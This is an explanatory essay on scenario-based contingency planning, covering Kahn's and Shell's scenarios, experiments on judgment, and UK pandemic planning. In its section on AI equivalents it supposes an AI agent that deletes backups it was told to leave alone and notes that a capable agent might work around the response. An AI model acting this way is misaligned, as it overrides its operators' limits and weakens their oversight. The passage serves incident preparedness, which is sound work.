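# Scenario planning for AI incidents: the methods and their track record

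## What scenario-based contingency planning is

Scenario-based contingency planning is a method of preparing for emergencies. Planners describe an event that could happen, work out how it would affect their organisation, write down who should do what, and rehearse the response. Armed forces, power companies, hospitals and governments have worked this way for decades. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now use parts of the method to prepare for systems that cause serious harm or act outside the limits their operators set.

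The real event always differs from the scenario, sometimes in details that do not matter and sometimes in the one respect the whole plan relied on. The method's usefulness therefore depends on how much of the preparation still works despite those differences.

### Forecast, scenario, plan, exercise

People in this field use four terms loosely, and mixing them up has practical consequences. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, often with a probability, such as a one-in-five chance that a region loses power for a day this winter. A scenario describes a course of events that planners use to prepare, without claiming that the events will happen. *Looking back on looking forward* (European Environment Agency, 2009), a review of 52 studies of scenario planning, describes the difference as one between what will happen and what might.

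A contingency plan is one that an organisation prepares in advance for an event that may or may not occur. *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021), the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's handbook for state and local governments, defines a plan as "a set of intended actions through which one expects to achieve a goal". The fallback plan is the part of a contingency plan that covers what to stop, switch to or restore when people can no longer rely on a system. An exercise is a rehearsal of a plan, and can range from a discussion around a table to a full field drill.

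A manager who treats a scenario as a forecast will prepare for that one course of events and neglect similar ones. Managers can also make the mistake of treating a plan as a script. FEMA wants plans that can be adapted to the actual situation, and it lists long, overly detailed documents that responders do not use among the common planning mistakes. It also distinguishes deliberate plans, which staff write over weeks or months in quiet times, from incident plans, which staff write when an event is close or under way and in which facts replace some or all of the earlier assumptions.

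Exercises are not predictions either, though a vivid game can feel like one. In *Scenario Designs*, a RAND study of crisis games in which teams play rival governments, deLeon (1973) insisted that such games do not predict. He cited Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier, who ran a series of them in the mid-1950s and found that they could neither test strategies nor forecast political developments with any real confidence. The games did give the two researchers a better idea of which questions to study next.

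### Where the method came from

American officers were writing plans for hypothetical wars early in the twentieth century. Michael Fitzsimmons's *Scenario Planning and Strategy in the Pentagon* (2019), a monograph for the U.S. Army War College, begins its history with the "color plans", in which military staff explored possible conflicts with Japan (War Plan Orange), Germany (Black) and the United Kingdom (Red). Players of war games at the US Naval War College called the description that set up a game the "general situation". By 1966, according to the web page *The Term Scenario*, a report on the college's gaming noted that "scenario" was coming into use alongside or in place of that phrase.

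RAND, a California research institute that advised the US Air Force, claims some of the credit for bringing the word "scenario" into defence planning. The strategist Herman Kahn was the central figure there. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) recounts that in the 1950s Kahn and his colleague Irwin Mann asked analysts to distinguish statistical uncertainty from real uncertainty. Statistical uncertainty comes from random variation and can be handled mathematically. Real uncertainty comes from differing assumptions and objectives, such as how to weigh civilian against military deaths, and calculation cannot settle it. RAND's analysts were then using computers to compare thousands of possible weapon systems under idealised conditions, and Kahn thought this did not address real uncertainty.

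No one had data on a war between two nuclear powers either, so Kahn wrote the war out as a story and examined it. He used scenarios to answer the question "Precisely how might some hypothetical situation come about, step by step?" and then to work out what each actor could do at every step to prevent, divert or help along the process. The word came from theater, where a scenario was the synopsis of a plot.

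In *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn (1967) argued that writing a scenario forces an analyst to deal with details and dynamics that abstract discussion skips, and that invented cases can partly substitute for real ones when those are scarce. Some critics thought only a paranoid mind could devise such plots, and others feared that scenarios divorced from reality would mislead. Kahn replied that planners have to care about the unpleasant ways things go wrong. He added that a scenario's being unrealistic is a reason for rejecting that scenario but not the method, because scenarios are not meant as predictions.

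This defence works better for a discussion than for a plan. deLeon pointed out that a game meant to yield policy recommendations needs an accurate scenario, and that the chance of writing one is slim. His example was Richard Brody's simulation of the spread of nuclear weapons, which scholars cited as an illustration of what a world of many nuclear powers might bring. In Brody's scenario, several countries acquired the bomb simultaneously, which did not happen. A contingency plan has much the same problem, because an organisation buys supplies and trains people based on the scenario and may be poorly prepared if it is wrong in a respect that matters.

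Companies took up scenarios in the 1960s and 1970s. Kahn left RAND in 1961 and helped to found the Hudson Institute, which from 1964 sold firms access to reports and seminars on the future. Ian Wilson of General Electric and Pierre Wack of the oil company Royal Dutch Shell approached him to find out whether the technique would suit business. According to *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009), they ended up changing the meaning of the word, from Kahn's path leading out of the present to a picture of the world at a later date, whatever the route to it. Wilson's team drew four versions of the American consumer market of 1980. Wack's drew two futures for international oil, which began the best-known scenario programme in business. Emergency planners need scenarios in Kahn's sense, because responders have to know what goes wrong first and what follows from it.

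Wilson and Wack also disagreed about probabilities. Wilson's team attached them to its scenarios, but Wack refused because he thought numbers would make scenarios look like the forecasts he wanted managers to stop relying on. Millett, who worked on more than a hundred scenario projects, thinks that without probabilities executives drift towards the futures that suit their company's culture and hopes, and that probabilities make them consider likely futures they would rather ignore. His colleagues at the research organisation Battelle built scenarios out of probabilities. Experts listed up to 24 factors, gave each two to four possible outcomes with starting probabilities, and judged how each outcome would affect the others. Software then worked out which combinations turned up most often. The disagreement is less sharp for emergencies, because a planner needs at least a rough sense of likelihood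 to choose which events to plan for, but much less of one to work out what to do after an event has begun.

By the early 1960s, the US Atomic Energy Commission was judging reactor sites by postulating the worst accident it considered credible and calculating how much radiation people nearby would receive. This practice led to the design basis, the most severe event that a plant or system is built to withstand. Civil-defence officials, concerned first with nuclear attack, wrote planning guides for local governments. Some of the material behind FEMA's handbook goes back to federal documents of the 1960s, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FEMA Releases All-Hazard Emergency Operations Planning Guide* (2009). The handbook now covers floods, wildfires and chemical spills as well as attacks. The Pentagon set up a formal department-wide scenario process only in 2002, partly because its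 planners had been basing their requirements mostly on a single pair of wars, against Iraq and North Korea.

### Six steps, and a hospital without power

Scenario-based contingency planning has six steps, from imagining an event to responding to it. A hospital preparing for a power cut would go through them roughly like this.

1. Choose the scenarios. The hospital cannot work through everything, so a small group lists the ways it could lose power and picks a few, perhaps a storm that brings down the lines and a fire in the hospital's own switch room.

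2. Set how severe they are. An hour without power and four days without power are different emergencies. The group settles on 48 hours, and that figure decides how much diesel the hospital stores.

3. Write a plan on stated assumptions. Staff record which wards keep their supply and who looks after the patients on ventilators. They also record what they are taking for granted: that the generators start, that a fuel lorry can get through, that enough of the night shift can reach the building. Once these assumptions are on paper, somebody can check them.

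4. Rehearse the plan. The managers first talk it through around a table. Later the engineers run the building on its generators for an hour, and find that the pharmacy's refrigerators are on the wrong circuit.

5. Recognise the event when it comes. A real cut may begin with a stopped lift and two dark monitors on one ward, and nurses will suspect the monitors before they suspect the supply. Somebody has to see that this is the event in the plan, or that it is something else.

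6. Act. The duty manager postpones operations, cuts power to the offices, and departs from the plan where the facts differ from its assumptions. Planners can make this easier by writing in a few branches. FEMA's example is a hurricane that might follow the coast, travel up a large bay or take a middle track, with separate options for each course and no attempt to cover every smaller variation.

Planners can choose the wrong scenarios or misjudge their severity, perhaps years before an incident, and rehearsals seldom expose these mistakes because a drill usually starts from the same description as the plan. During an incident, staff have to recognize what is happening and act on it under pressure and with poor information. A hospital that chose its scenarios and severity levels well can still spend the first hour arguing about whether the monitors are broken.

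### The AI equivalents

An AI developer faces these tasks at two moments. The first is before it deploys a system, when it chooses scenarios and sets their severity by writing a threat model, an account of how the system could cause serious harm. Its staff use the threat model to decide what to test and guard against. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, organise much of their safety testing this way. A threat model might describe a person without laboratory training who uses the system's advice to grow a dangerous pathogen. The developer can then design a test of how much the advice would help. It can also set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it must add specified safeguards.

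After deployment, the counterpart is the fallback plan. Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a system that carries out computer tasks by itself, to look after its servers, and the agent starts deleting backups it was told to leave alone. This would be an AI control incident, in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break limits its operator set. With a fallback plan, the staff know who may cut off the agent's access, how to run the servers by hand in the meantime, and which copies to restore the data from.

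Contingency planning is harder for an AI developer than for the hospital in three ways. Power cuts are common, so the hospital can learn from its own and its neighbours', but serious AI incidents have a short history. The developer therefore has to invent much of its threat model, and the result is close to Kahn's artificial case history, with few real cases to check it against. AI systems also change more from year to year than a diesel generator does, so a fallback plan for an AI agent may describe a version that the company has already replaced. Finally, unlike a storm, a capable agent or a person misusing one might work around the response.

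### What it means for a plan to miss reality

When people say a plan missed reality, they may mean any of three failures. The simplest is that no scenario covered the event, as when a faulty software update locks a hospital out of its patient records while the power stays on. Kahn acknowledged early on that scenarios may do little or nothing for the possibilities they do not focus on. The European Environment Agency's reviewers found signs that such gaps are systematic. They cite an appendix to the work of the Hart-Rudman Commission, which warned the US government in 1999 of a terrorist attack on the scale of the one in 2001. The appendix examined 20 scenario studies of American national security, all of which tended to extrapolate current concerns. In another comparison, of 22 scenario studies, none of the exercises that relied on formal models included a surprise. These findings show what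 planners left out, but not how much harm the omissions later caused.

A plan can also name the right event and get its size wrong. For example, a hospital may prepare for a power failure by storing two days of fuel, and then lose power for five. This may be a mistake, or someone may have knowingly accepted the risk of a longer outage when deciding how much fuel to store. A design basis makes that decision explicit, but many other plans don't, so nobody can tell afterwards whether the planners misjudged the risk or accepted it.

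The remaining failure is to foresee an event and do nothing. The hospital's engineers report that the generators stand in a basement that floods, and the board accepts the report but postpones moving them for lack of money. The river then rises before they are moved. Research on companies, cited by the European Environment Agency, suggests one reason: managers may reject scenarios that identify threats for which they have no workable response. Sometimes the scenarios hardly reach the people in charge. In his U.S. Army War College monograph, Fitzsimmons notes that the memoirs of three defence secretaries, Donald Rumsfeld, Robert Gates and Leon Panetta, never mention the Pentagon's scenario process in many hundreds of pages. Memoirs leave out a great deal of staff work, so this is weak evidence by itself, but it fits his wider finding that the process has helped develop particular capabilities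 and programmes more than it has helped with strategy.

Whether an event counts as unlisted or merely underestimated depends on how broadly the planners worded the list. A fire in the switch room that cuts the power falls under "loss of power" but not under "a storm brings down the lines". With broad enough headings, an organisation can say that it foresaw nearly everything. A stricter test is whether staff who followed the plan would have done something useful in the event that occurred. By that test, an AI developer that lists "loss of control" as a danger has foreseen very little until it has also worked out what its engineers would notice first and what they would then switch off.

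## Whether scenarios improve judgment and decisions

People usually cite Royal Dutch Shell as evidence that scenarios work, because its planners described an oil crisis to senior managers about a year before one began in October 1973. Much of today's practice descends from that episode. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) cites an estimate from a US government report that 85 per cent of the scenario studies it covered used Shell's process or a version of it. Experiments on whether scenarios improve judgment are much scarcer, and they support a smaller claim than the Shell story does.

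### Shell before the oil shock

In 1965 Shell introduced the Unified Planning Machinery, a computerised system that planned the company's business six years ahead and assumed steady growth. That year it also gave Ted Newland, a company veteran, a small office in London and told him to think about the future. Studies of the year 2000, and a later exercise in which a dozen of Shell's largest companies and divisions looked fifteen years ahead, suggested that the world's growing demand for oil would fall mainly on the Middle East, where the producing countries would have good reasons not to meet it.

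Pierre Wack joined Shell's planners in London in 1971. Their first four scenarios that year varied the obvious uncertainties, such as economic growth and the taxes that producing countries charged. Wack recalls in *Scenarios* (1985) that senior managers found nothing in them to act on. The planners then examined each oil producer, asking how much oil it had and how much revenue it could usefully spend. Saudi Arabia could have pumped 20 million barrels a day by 1985, but it could not have spent the income, and money in the bank would lose value to inflation. Indonesia needed the money but lacked the reserves. Iran's reserves would start to shrink within about five years, after which it would gain more from raising prices than from raising output. The planners concluded that no country had both the oil and the motive to produce as much as the forecasts required.

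In September 1972 the planners showed top management six scenarios in two groups. In the first group, oil supply broke down around 1975, when a price agreement between the oil companies and the producers came up for renegotiation. In the second, there was enough oil, and the planners spelled out what that would require. One of these scenarios, nicknamed "three miracles", required huge new discoveries in every oil region at once, producers willing to drain their reserves to suit their customers, and no war or accident in a system without spare capacity.

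The planners were right about the cause and direction of the price change, but the embargo came two years earlier than they had assumed, and the price rise was much larger. Jefferson (2022), who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, gives the figures in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*. The highest price in the January 1973 scenarios was $6.15 a barrel, in one called "Energy Crisis". Before joining Shell, Jefferson had given its chairman his own guess of $10 to $12, and he writes that the actual rise was in line with what he and the chairman expected. Still, $6.15 was an improvement on the highest price in a January 1971 Shell study, which attached probabilities to future prices and went no higher than $2.75 for 1975.

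Managers acted on the scenarios less than the legend implies. Wack thought he had persuaded a large share of them in 1972, but he later found that no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were acting on what they had heard. In 1973 his team dropped the comfortable scenarios and told managers that a disruption was certain and only its timing was uncertain. It added two "phantom" scenarios in which the crisis arrived five or fifteen years late, so that managers could work out how much they would regret preparing too early. The planners warned exploration managers that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and refiners that refining would become a low-growth business. Wack writes that the events of October convinced anyone who still doubted. Managers who changed course because of the embargo did not do so because of a scenario, although the scenarios may have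 helped them understand sooner what was happening.

Shell (2013) puts the financial gains from these scenarios in the billions of dollars, from selling refineries and other installations or deciding not to replace them. This is the company's own claim, and nobody can observe what Shell would have done without the scenarios. By the same reasoning, the scenarios also deserve blame for a failed investment in nuclear power. One of the 1971 scenarios gave coal and nuclear energy a much larger share of the market, and in 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, a company with a gas-cooled reactor design. Shell concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices, and Gulf bought out Shell's share in 1981. Jimmy Davidson, who ran Shell's planning at the time, later said that the work of Newland's group had led directly to the coal and nuclear investments.

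Shell also took its warnings to the governments of oil-consuming countries. After those talks, Wack believed that the governments would react only after the event. In *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*, Turnbull (2022) used Wack's papers and British government records to trace Shell's ideas into Edward Heath's government, where they shaped how ministers and officials understood the crisis.

Historians disagree about how much of the Shell story to believe. Fosbrook argues that scenarios gained their standing through the late twentieth-century trade in "thought leadership", and doubts that Wack's work altered Shell's operations. Turnbull welcomes this skepticism but finds evidence in Wack's papers that the work did influence the company. Andersson (2021) argues in *Ghost in a Shell* that the management literature has mythologised the episode, and that Shell used scenarios partly to persuade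 governments and the public that multinational oil companies still had a role. Even Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025), who recommend scenario planning in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, write that Shell ignored its first scenarios because a small group of central planners had written them without involving enough top leaders. Their account is harsher than Wack's, but both describe good foresight that had little influence at first.

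Shell's foresight may have had more to do with knowing the oil market than with the scenario format. BP foresaw a supply constraint in a 1967 study, and other oil companies also warned governments. Madureira names the American official James Akins, alongside Wack and Newland, among those who anticipated the crisis. Wilkinson and Kupers, a former member of Shell's scenario team and a former Shell executive, report that after this success the company came close to shutting down its scenario operation at least three times, and that top managers largely ignored its scenarios in the 1980s. They argue that scenarios were valuable because they were tied to processes such as strategy and risk management, not because they predicted events.

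### Why a detailed story seems likelier than it is

A scenario in Kahn's sense is a chain of events, and it becomes less probable with each event added. If a story has six steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening once the previous steps have happened, the whole story has only a 26 per cent chance. It will probably go differently somewhere, even though each step is likely. Shell's planners used the same arithmetic to argue against the "three miracles" scenario. The company's exploration staff gave each of the three regions a 30 per cent chance of yielding the necessary oil, so if the regions were independent, the chance of all three succeeding was less than 3 per cent.

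Readers tend to find a story more probable as details are added, because each detail makes it more coherent. In July 1982 psychologists tested this on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts and many with experience of using scenarios. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The second estimate should not exceed the first, because the suspension happens in every case where both events happen. The geometric means of the answers were 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events.

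The forecasters made the same error, though less strongly, with a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption. They gave it a probability of 0.22 per cent by itself and 0.36 per cent when combined with a dramatic price rise. This error is called the conjunction fallacy. It probably occurs because people judge how well the cause would explain the effect, then start from that judgment when estimating the probability that both will happen.

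The fallacy can affect contingency planning in two ways. A vivid scenario may get more of the budget than a dull heading such as "loss of power from any cause", even though the heading covers that scenario and many others. Planners may also overestimate the chance that a response plan will work. The hospital's plan from the previous section works only if all its assumptions hold. Each of its many assumptions is unlikely to fail, but people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one will.

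People can be less likely to rate a combination of events as more common than one of those events alone when they count cases instead of estimating percentages. When psychologists asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent gave the second group the higher figure. Only 25 per cent made this mistake among 117 students who were asked how many men out of 100 fell into each group. The rate was 11 per cent among 360 students who also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. Emergency planners could similarly estimate in how many winters out of a hundred a storm would cut the lines, and in how many of those the road would also flood. The students were not writing scenarios, so this approach is promising but unproven for scenario planning. The psychologists thought scenarios were useful for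 stimulating the imagination and showing that something could happen, but misleading as the main way to estimate how likely it was.

Working through several scenarios can still lead people to overestimate probabilities. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which experts developed scenarios for different outcomes of a political situation. The outcomes were mutually exclusive and covered every possibility, so their probabilities should have added up to 1, but the experts' estimates came to more. An expert who thinks hard about each outcome in turn finds reasons for it and raises its probability without lowering the others. Somebody who ends up giving three such outcomes 50, 40 and 35 per cent has become more open-minded but less coherent, because the estimates add up to 125 per cent.

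Tetlock's experts had the opposite problem when events surprised them: they changed their minds too little. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that "foxes", who draw on many ideas, revised their beliefs by about 59 per cent of the amount the rules of probability required, compared with 19 per cent for "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea.

### Experiments with students and with working experts

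In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) found only three experiments in the literature on whether scenario planning influences managers' judgment, and all three used students.

Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, studied overconfidence, the tendency to set too narrow a range around an estimate. Business students forecast figures for issues they had chosen themselves, such as a firm's market share or profit margin, and widened their ranges after working with scenarios. Schoemaker's explanation is that a good story makes an unusual future seem likelier than it is (the conjunction fallacy), which offsets the habit of taking too few futures seriously. But the two errors need not be the same size, so the resulting range may be too wide or still too narrow. The experiment also had no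 control group, and some students might have widened their ranges just from thinking about the question twice.

In 1996, Kuhn and Sniezek did use a control group and got the opposite result. Their psychology undergraduates made forecasts covering five decades, on subjects such as world population and Chicago's murder rate, and those who had read at least one scenario were more confident than those who had read none. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the experiments were designed differently or because Schoemaker's students knew their subjects better. In the remaining experiment, from 2013, Meissner and Wulf found that scenarios reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. Their students also rated their own decisions as better, but this is weak evidence that the decisions were better.

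Phadnis and colleagues then ran workshops with practitioners: owners of freight carriers, transport executives at large firms and government planners. The first, at a US state transport department, covered 16 possible investments, and the second, at a US ocean port, covered 15. The host agencies said they would consider the answers in their planning. A few days beforehand, each expert stated whether the agency should make each investment, looking 30 years ahead, and how confident they were. The researchers then randomly assigned the experts to one of three or four scenarios, balancing the groups by type of employer. In the morning, each group discussed its scenario, divided 100 points among the investments and vetoed the wasteful ones. The experts answered the original questions again, spent the afternoon comparing results across all the scenarios, and answered a third time.

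By the end of the day, experts had changed 189 of 343 judgments (55 per cent) at the state transport department and 198 of 285 (69 per cent) at the port. Their confidence did not change overall. At the port it averaged 0.811 before the workshop and 0.814 after it, so the experts there showed neither the drop in confidence that Schoemaker found nor the rise that Kuhn and Sniezek found.

Experts' judgments tended to shift to match the scenario they were randomly assigned. After the morning session at the port, experts had changed 62 of their judgments on investments that their group had rated useful in its scenario, 39 of them favourably. They had changed 70 on investments the group considered wasteful, 48 of them unfavourably. The comparison is partly circular, because each expert had voted in the group's rating. Even so, the randomly assigned scenario influenced the experts' advice on investments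 meant to last for decades.

The experts who were most certain of their judgments beforehand changed them least often. At the port, experts who were certain of a judgment changed it 37 per cent of the time, against 71 per cent for all judgments, and the results at the state transport department were similar. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the scenario may have matched what these experts already expected, or that people dismiss a story that contradicts a firm belief. An organisation that uses scenarios to challenge its most confident people may find that they have more effect on everyone else.

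These workshops had no control group, because the agencies wanted every participant's advice, and some answers would have changed on a second asking even without the scenarios. The experts were not accountable for their recommendations, and they used the scenarios for one day, whereas Shell's managers used theirs year after year. Most importantly, the measurements cover only changes of opinion, and nobody will know for decades whether the new advice was better than the old.

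### Energy projections checked against events

Most scenario exercises produce nothing that anyone could score for accuracy. Energy is an exception, because government agencies and oil companies publish figures for future supply and demand and keep the old editions. The US Energy Information Administration publishes retrospective reviews that compare its past projections with the actual figures. The best-known miss is the International Energy Agency's projection of solar power. For years, the main scenario in its annual outlook showed new solar installations levelling off, but they kept growing.

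Oil companies made similar mistakes. Greenpeace, a campaign group with an obvious interest in the result, found that ExxonMobil's first published outlook, from 2005, projected that wind and solar would reach 1 per cent of world energy production by 2030. They reached it in 2012. Greenpeace also found that every BP outlook since the first in 2011 had wrongly predicted a sudden slowdown in renewable energy. Ordinary surprises would make some projections too high and others too low, so a run of misses in the same direction suggests that the forecasters kept carrying over an assumption from one edition to the next.

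Defenders of scenario planning usually reply that scenarios are not forecasts, so a mismatch with events does not count against them. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (Cornelius et al., 2005) adds that forecasts assume tomorrow will resemble today, so they fail when they matter most. The International Energy Agency can also argue that its scenarios show where a given set of policies would lead, and that governments change their policies.

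The defence that scenarios are not predictions is sound for a single scenario. It is weaker for a set, which is supposed to cover the range of what might happen and does that badly if events keep falling outside it in the same direction. Wack himself published an example from a major oil company well regarded for its professionalism. In 1978 the company projected a range for world oil demand, and by 1984 actual demand was far outside it. Advocates also often apply the defence inconsistently, saying that Shell's scenarios were never predictions and then praising them for coming true. Anyone who uses it to excuse the missed solar boom cannot count the 1973 oil shock in the method's favour.

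### What scenarios do change

Firms adopted scenario planning long before anyone had tested it. By 1981, 38 per cent of the thousand largest American companies were using scenarios, according to a survey that Phadnis and colleagues cite. They call the evidence of an effect on managers' thinking "almost nonexistent". Schoemaker, whose articles on the subject are among the most cited, described the evidence of its usefulness in 2004 as anecdotal. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* opens with one such anecdote, about a credit union whose only corporate sponsor was the energy company Enron. Its managers had considered scenarios in which they could not count on Enron for growth, had reduced their dependence on it, and so survived when it collapsed in 2001. Such anecdotes are weak evidence because people seldom write about organizations that used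 scenarios and failed anyway.

Better evidence will remain hard to get for some time because practitioners run scenarios differently, firms keep their strategy work private, and a decision's outcome depends on much besides the process behind it. One study found that companies using scenarios grew faster and earned higher profits, but successful companies may simply have more time and money for such exercises. Wilkinson and Kupers are more optimistic, citing a survey of 77 large companies in which formal foresight work appeared to improve the companies' ability to notice and respond to change. But such surveys depend largely on firms' judgments of their own work.

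The clearest measured benefit is a change in the options people are willing to consider. In their third workshop, at a US federal transport agency, Phadnis and colleagues asked 27 experts how to invest in 13 types of infrastructure, such as ports and border crossings. The four choices ran from building specific projects, the least flexible, to setting aside money for that type and deciding later. The experts chose specific projects in 65 per cent of their answers before the workshop and 50 per cent afterwards. The share for the second most flexible choice rose from 12 to 23 per cent. The questionnaire told the experts which options were more flexible, which may have influenced their answers. Half the answers still favoured specific projects, perhaps because the experts thought American roads and ports needed the work in any future.

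Around 2011, a chemical company that Schoemaker and Phadnis call Alchemy tested its supply-chain plans for Asia against four scenarios and gave priority to projects that could succeed in several of them. By mid-2014 those projects had gone ahead smoothly, and the company was suspending projects that suited only one scenario. The exercise also made managers quicker to notice the slowdown in China. Robust decision making turns the same principle, keeping options that hold up across many futures, into a formal procedure.

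Wider attention does not always lead to action. Schoemaker and Phadnis describe an American city's water utility whose planning team wrote varied scenarios of supply and demand and gave them to operational managers. Most of the managers did not know what to do with them, and when somebody proposed another round ten years later, few people wanted to take part. At a large transport company, senior managers enjoyed exploring the future of electric lorries but hesitated to show the results to their own executives, because scenarios looked like fiction beside the data they normally presented. Emergency planners have an advantage because their scenarios are supposed to lead to specific preparations, such as a stock of fuel, a list of names and a drill. Whether drills improve the response is a separate question, with its own evidence.

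## Choosing which scenarios to plan for

Before writing plans or running drills, planners have to decide which events to prepare for. Governments usually start from a risk register, a list of dangers with a rating for each. Britain's makes a good case study because the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, obtained many of the internal papers behind it. In her *Module 1 report*, the Inquiry's chair, the former judge Heather Hallett (2024), concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

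### From a long list to one scenario per risk

The UK government has kept a classified assessment of national risks since 2005 and published a shorter version, the National Risk Register, since 2008. The Cabinet Office and other departments agree which risks to include. The department responsible for each risk then writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version of the risk excluding highly unlikely variants. Officials rate each scenario for likelihood and impact and plot it on a grid.

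Officials rate each risk in the UK's National Risk Register from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). An accident or natural hazard scores 1 for likelihood if it has less than a 0.2 per cent chance of happening within five years, and 5 if the chance is above 25 per cent. For terrorism and other malicious acts, officials look only two years ahead because those threats change faster. They score impact on seven kinds of harm, such as casualties and economic damage, and the most severe kind drives the rating. Of the 95 entries in the 2026 register, a pandemic and a loss of drinking water rank as the most severe, according to the Business Continuity Institute's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026).

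Each step of this process leaves something out, starting with drawing up the list, because officials can only rate risks they can assess. The internal method, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released, appears to treat a lack of evidence as a reason to exclude a risk. This keeps guesswork off the register but favours dangers that have already happened somewhere. Several changes in the 2026 edition followed recent events. Officials added "digital resilience failure" after the global IT outage of July 2024, revised the entry on a national power cut after the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, and added a cyber attack on water infrastructure after reports of real attacks.

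A single scenario for each risk leaves out the different forms that risk can take. Officials want one so that they can compare a flood with a bomb on the same scales. But a pandemic might kill one in ten thousand of the people it infects or one in ten, and it might spread through the air, by touch or through insects. A plan that suits one of these pandemics may be useless for another.

The ratings then leave out the uncertainty. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, his officials told him that the chance of an influenza pandemic was 3 per cent in any year and that the reasonable worst case was 750,000 deaths. Officials had derived the 3 per cent from the three pandemics of the twentieth century, so it covered a pandemic of any severity, while the death toll applied only to the worst plausible one. A minister who combined the two figures would overestimate the chance of a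 pandemic that deadly.

Three events also give only a rough estimate of the rate. A rate of 3 per cent a year gives a chance of about 14 per cent over five years, which falls in the second-highest band of the 2026 scale. But three pandemics in a century are statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.6 to 9 per cent a year. The five-year chance could therefore be anywhere from about 3 per cent to more than a third, a range that covers three of the five bands.

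Finally, officials rated each risk separately, although one emergency can set off others and the response can also do damage. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, warned the Cabinet Office in July 2019 that its method did not capture these connections well enough. Nobody had assessed the risks of a lockdown, and the one imposed in 2020 partly accounted for a 25 per cent fall in Britain's economic output between February and April that year.

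### Two scenarios for infectious disease

Before 2020 the government's only reasonable worst-case scenarios for human infectious disease were an influenza pandemic and an outbreak of an emerging infectious disease, meaning a new one other than influenza. Hallett gives the figures from three successive assessments, in which "casualties" are people harmed but not killed.

| Assessment | Influenza: deaths | Influenza: casualties | Emerging disease: deaths | Emerging disease: casualties |
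|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 50% of the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 50% (30 million) | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 50% (32.8 million) | 200 | 2,000 |

The 2019 assessment's influenza scenario had about 4,000 times as many deaths as its emerging disease scenario, and no scenario had a death toll between the two. More than 200,000 people in the UK have since died with Covid-19 on their death certificates, despite lockdowns and vaccines. That is roughly a quarter of the deaths in the influenza scenario and a thousand times those in the emerging disease scenario.

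The smaller scenario was based on the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus that spread to several countries before health authorities contained it. In 2013 an expert committee advised the health department that an event of this kind was likely, but that it could not estimate likelihood or impact beyond that. The department still used SARS as its only model, so planners assumed that a new disease other than influenza would stay small, and in effect treated an unknown impact as 200 deaths.

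The scenarios also differed in what they assumed about the response. For the small outbreak, officials expected basic contact tracing to bring the disease under control. For the influenza pandemic, they left out the effect of any countermeasures, reasoning that it would depend on the virus. As a result, nobody planned for contact tracing on a national scale.

Between 2008 and 2019 the risk assessments repeatedly mentioned a national contingency plan for SARS. Hallett asked for it, received only interim plans from two public health agencies, and was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed. The devolved governments copied the assessment method and repeated its error. Scotland's 2018 assessment largely replaced the British population figures with Scottish ones.

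### A strategy for coping with deaths

The influenza scenario informed the UK's only pandemic strategy, which the Department of Health published in 2011. The strategy assumed that half the population would fall ill and up to 2.5 per cent of those people would die. For the 2020 population, that meant up to 837,500 deaths. It aimed for the country to be able to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in 15 weeks, perhaps half within three weeks.

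They thought a new virus would almost certainly be impossible to contain, either abroad or on arrival in Britain. Healthy people would therefore carry on with their normal lives as far as possible, while taking basic precautions. The strategy contained a strong presumption against legal compulsion and did not cover suppression, which means driving infections down far enough to reverse the spread. So when officials called the country well prepared, they meant it could manage deaths on this scale, and they had given little thought to preventing them.

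Hancock told the Inquiry that this "flawed doctrine" was a much bigger error than planning for influenza instead of a coronavirus. He had an interest in saying so, because he had kept the strategy for a year and a half before abandoning it in 2020. Jeremy Hunt, his predecessor, agreed. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, only "half" agreed. He said too little thought had gone into stopping a pandemic, but it was also sensible to have a plan for when everything else failed. The focus on influenza may also explain the doctrine. Influenza passes from person to person within days, which leaves contact tracers little time, so planners who had only influenza in mind had some reason to think containment hopeless.

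Some of the influenza preparations still helped:

- In March 2020 ministers turned a draft bill for an influenza pandemic, which officials had prepared after a 2016 exercise called Cygnus, into the Coronavirus Act.
- The health service drew on the masks and gloves in its influenza stockpile, although the stockpile held no gowns.
- The standard advice about washing hands, staying at home when ill and limiting close contact suited the new virus too.

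The stockpiled influenza antivirals, however, did nothing against a coronavirus. The parts of the planning that still applied were mostly those that did not depend on which virus arrived. Even Hallett, who thought the strategy deeply flawed, found nothing wrong with its stated objectives of limiting harm to health, society and the economy and keeping the public's trust.

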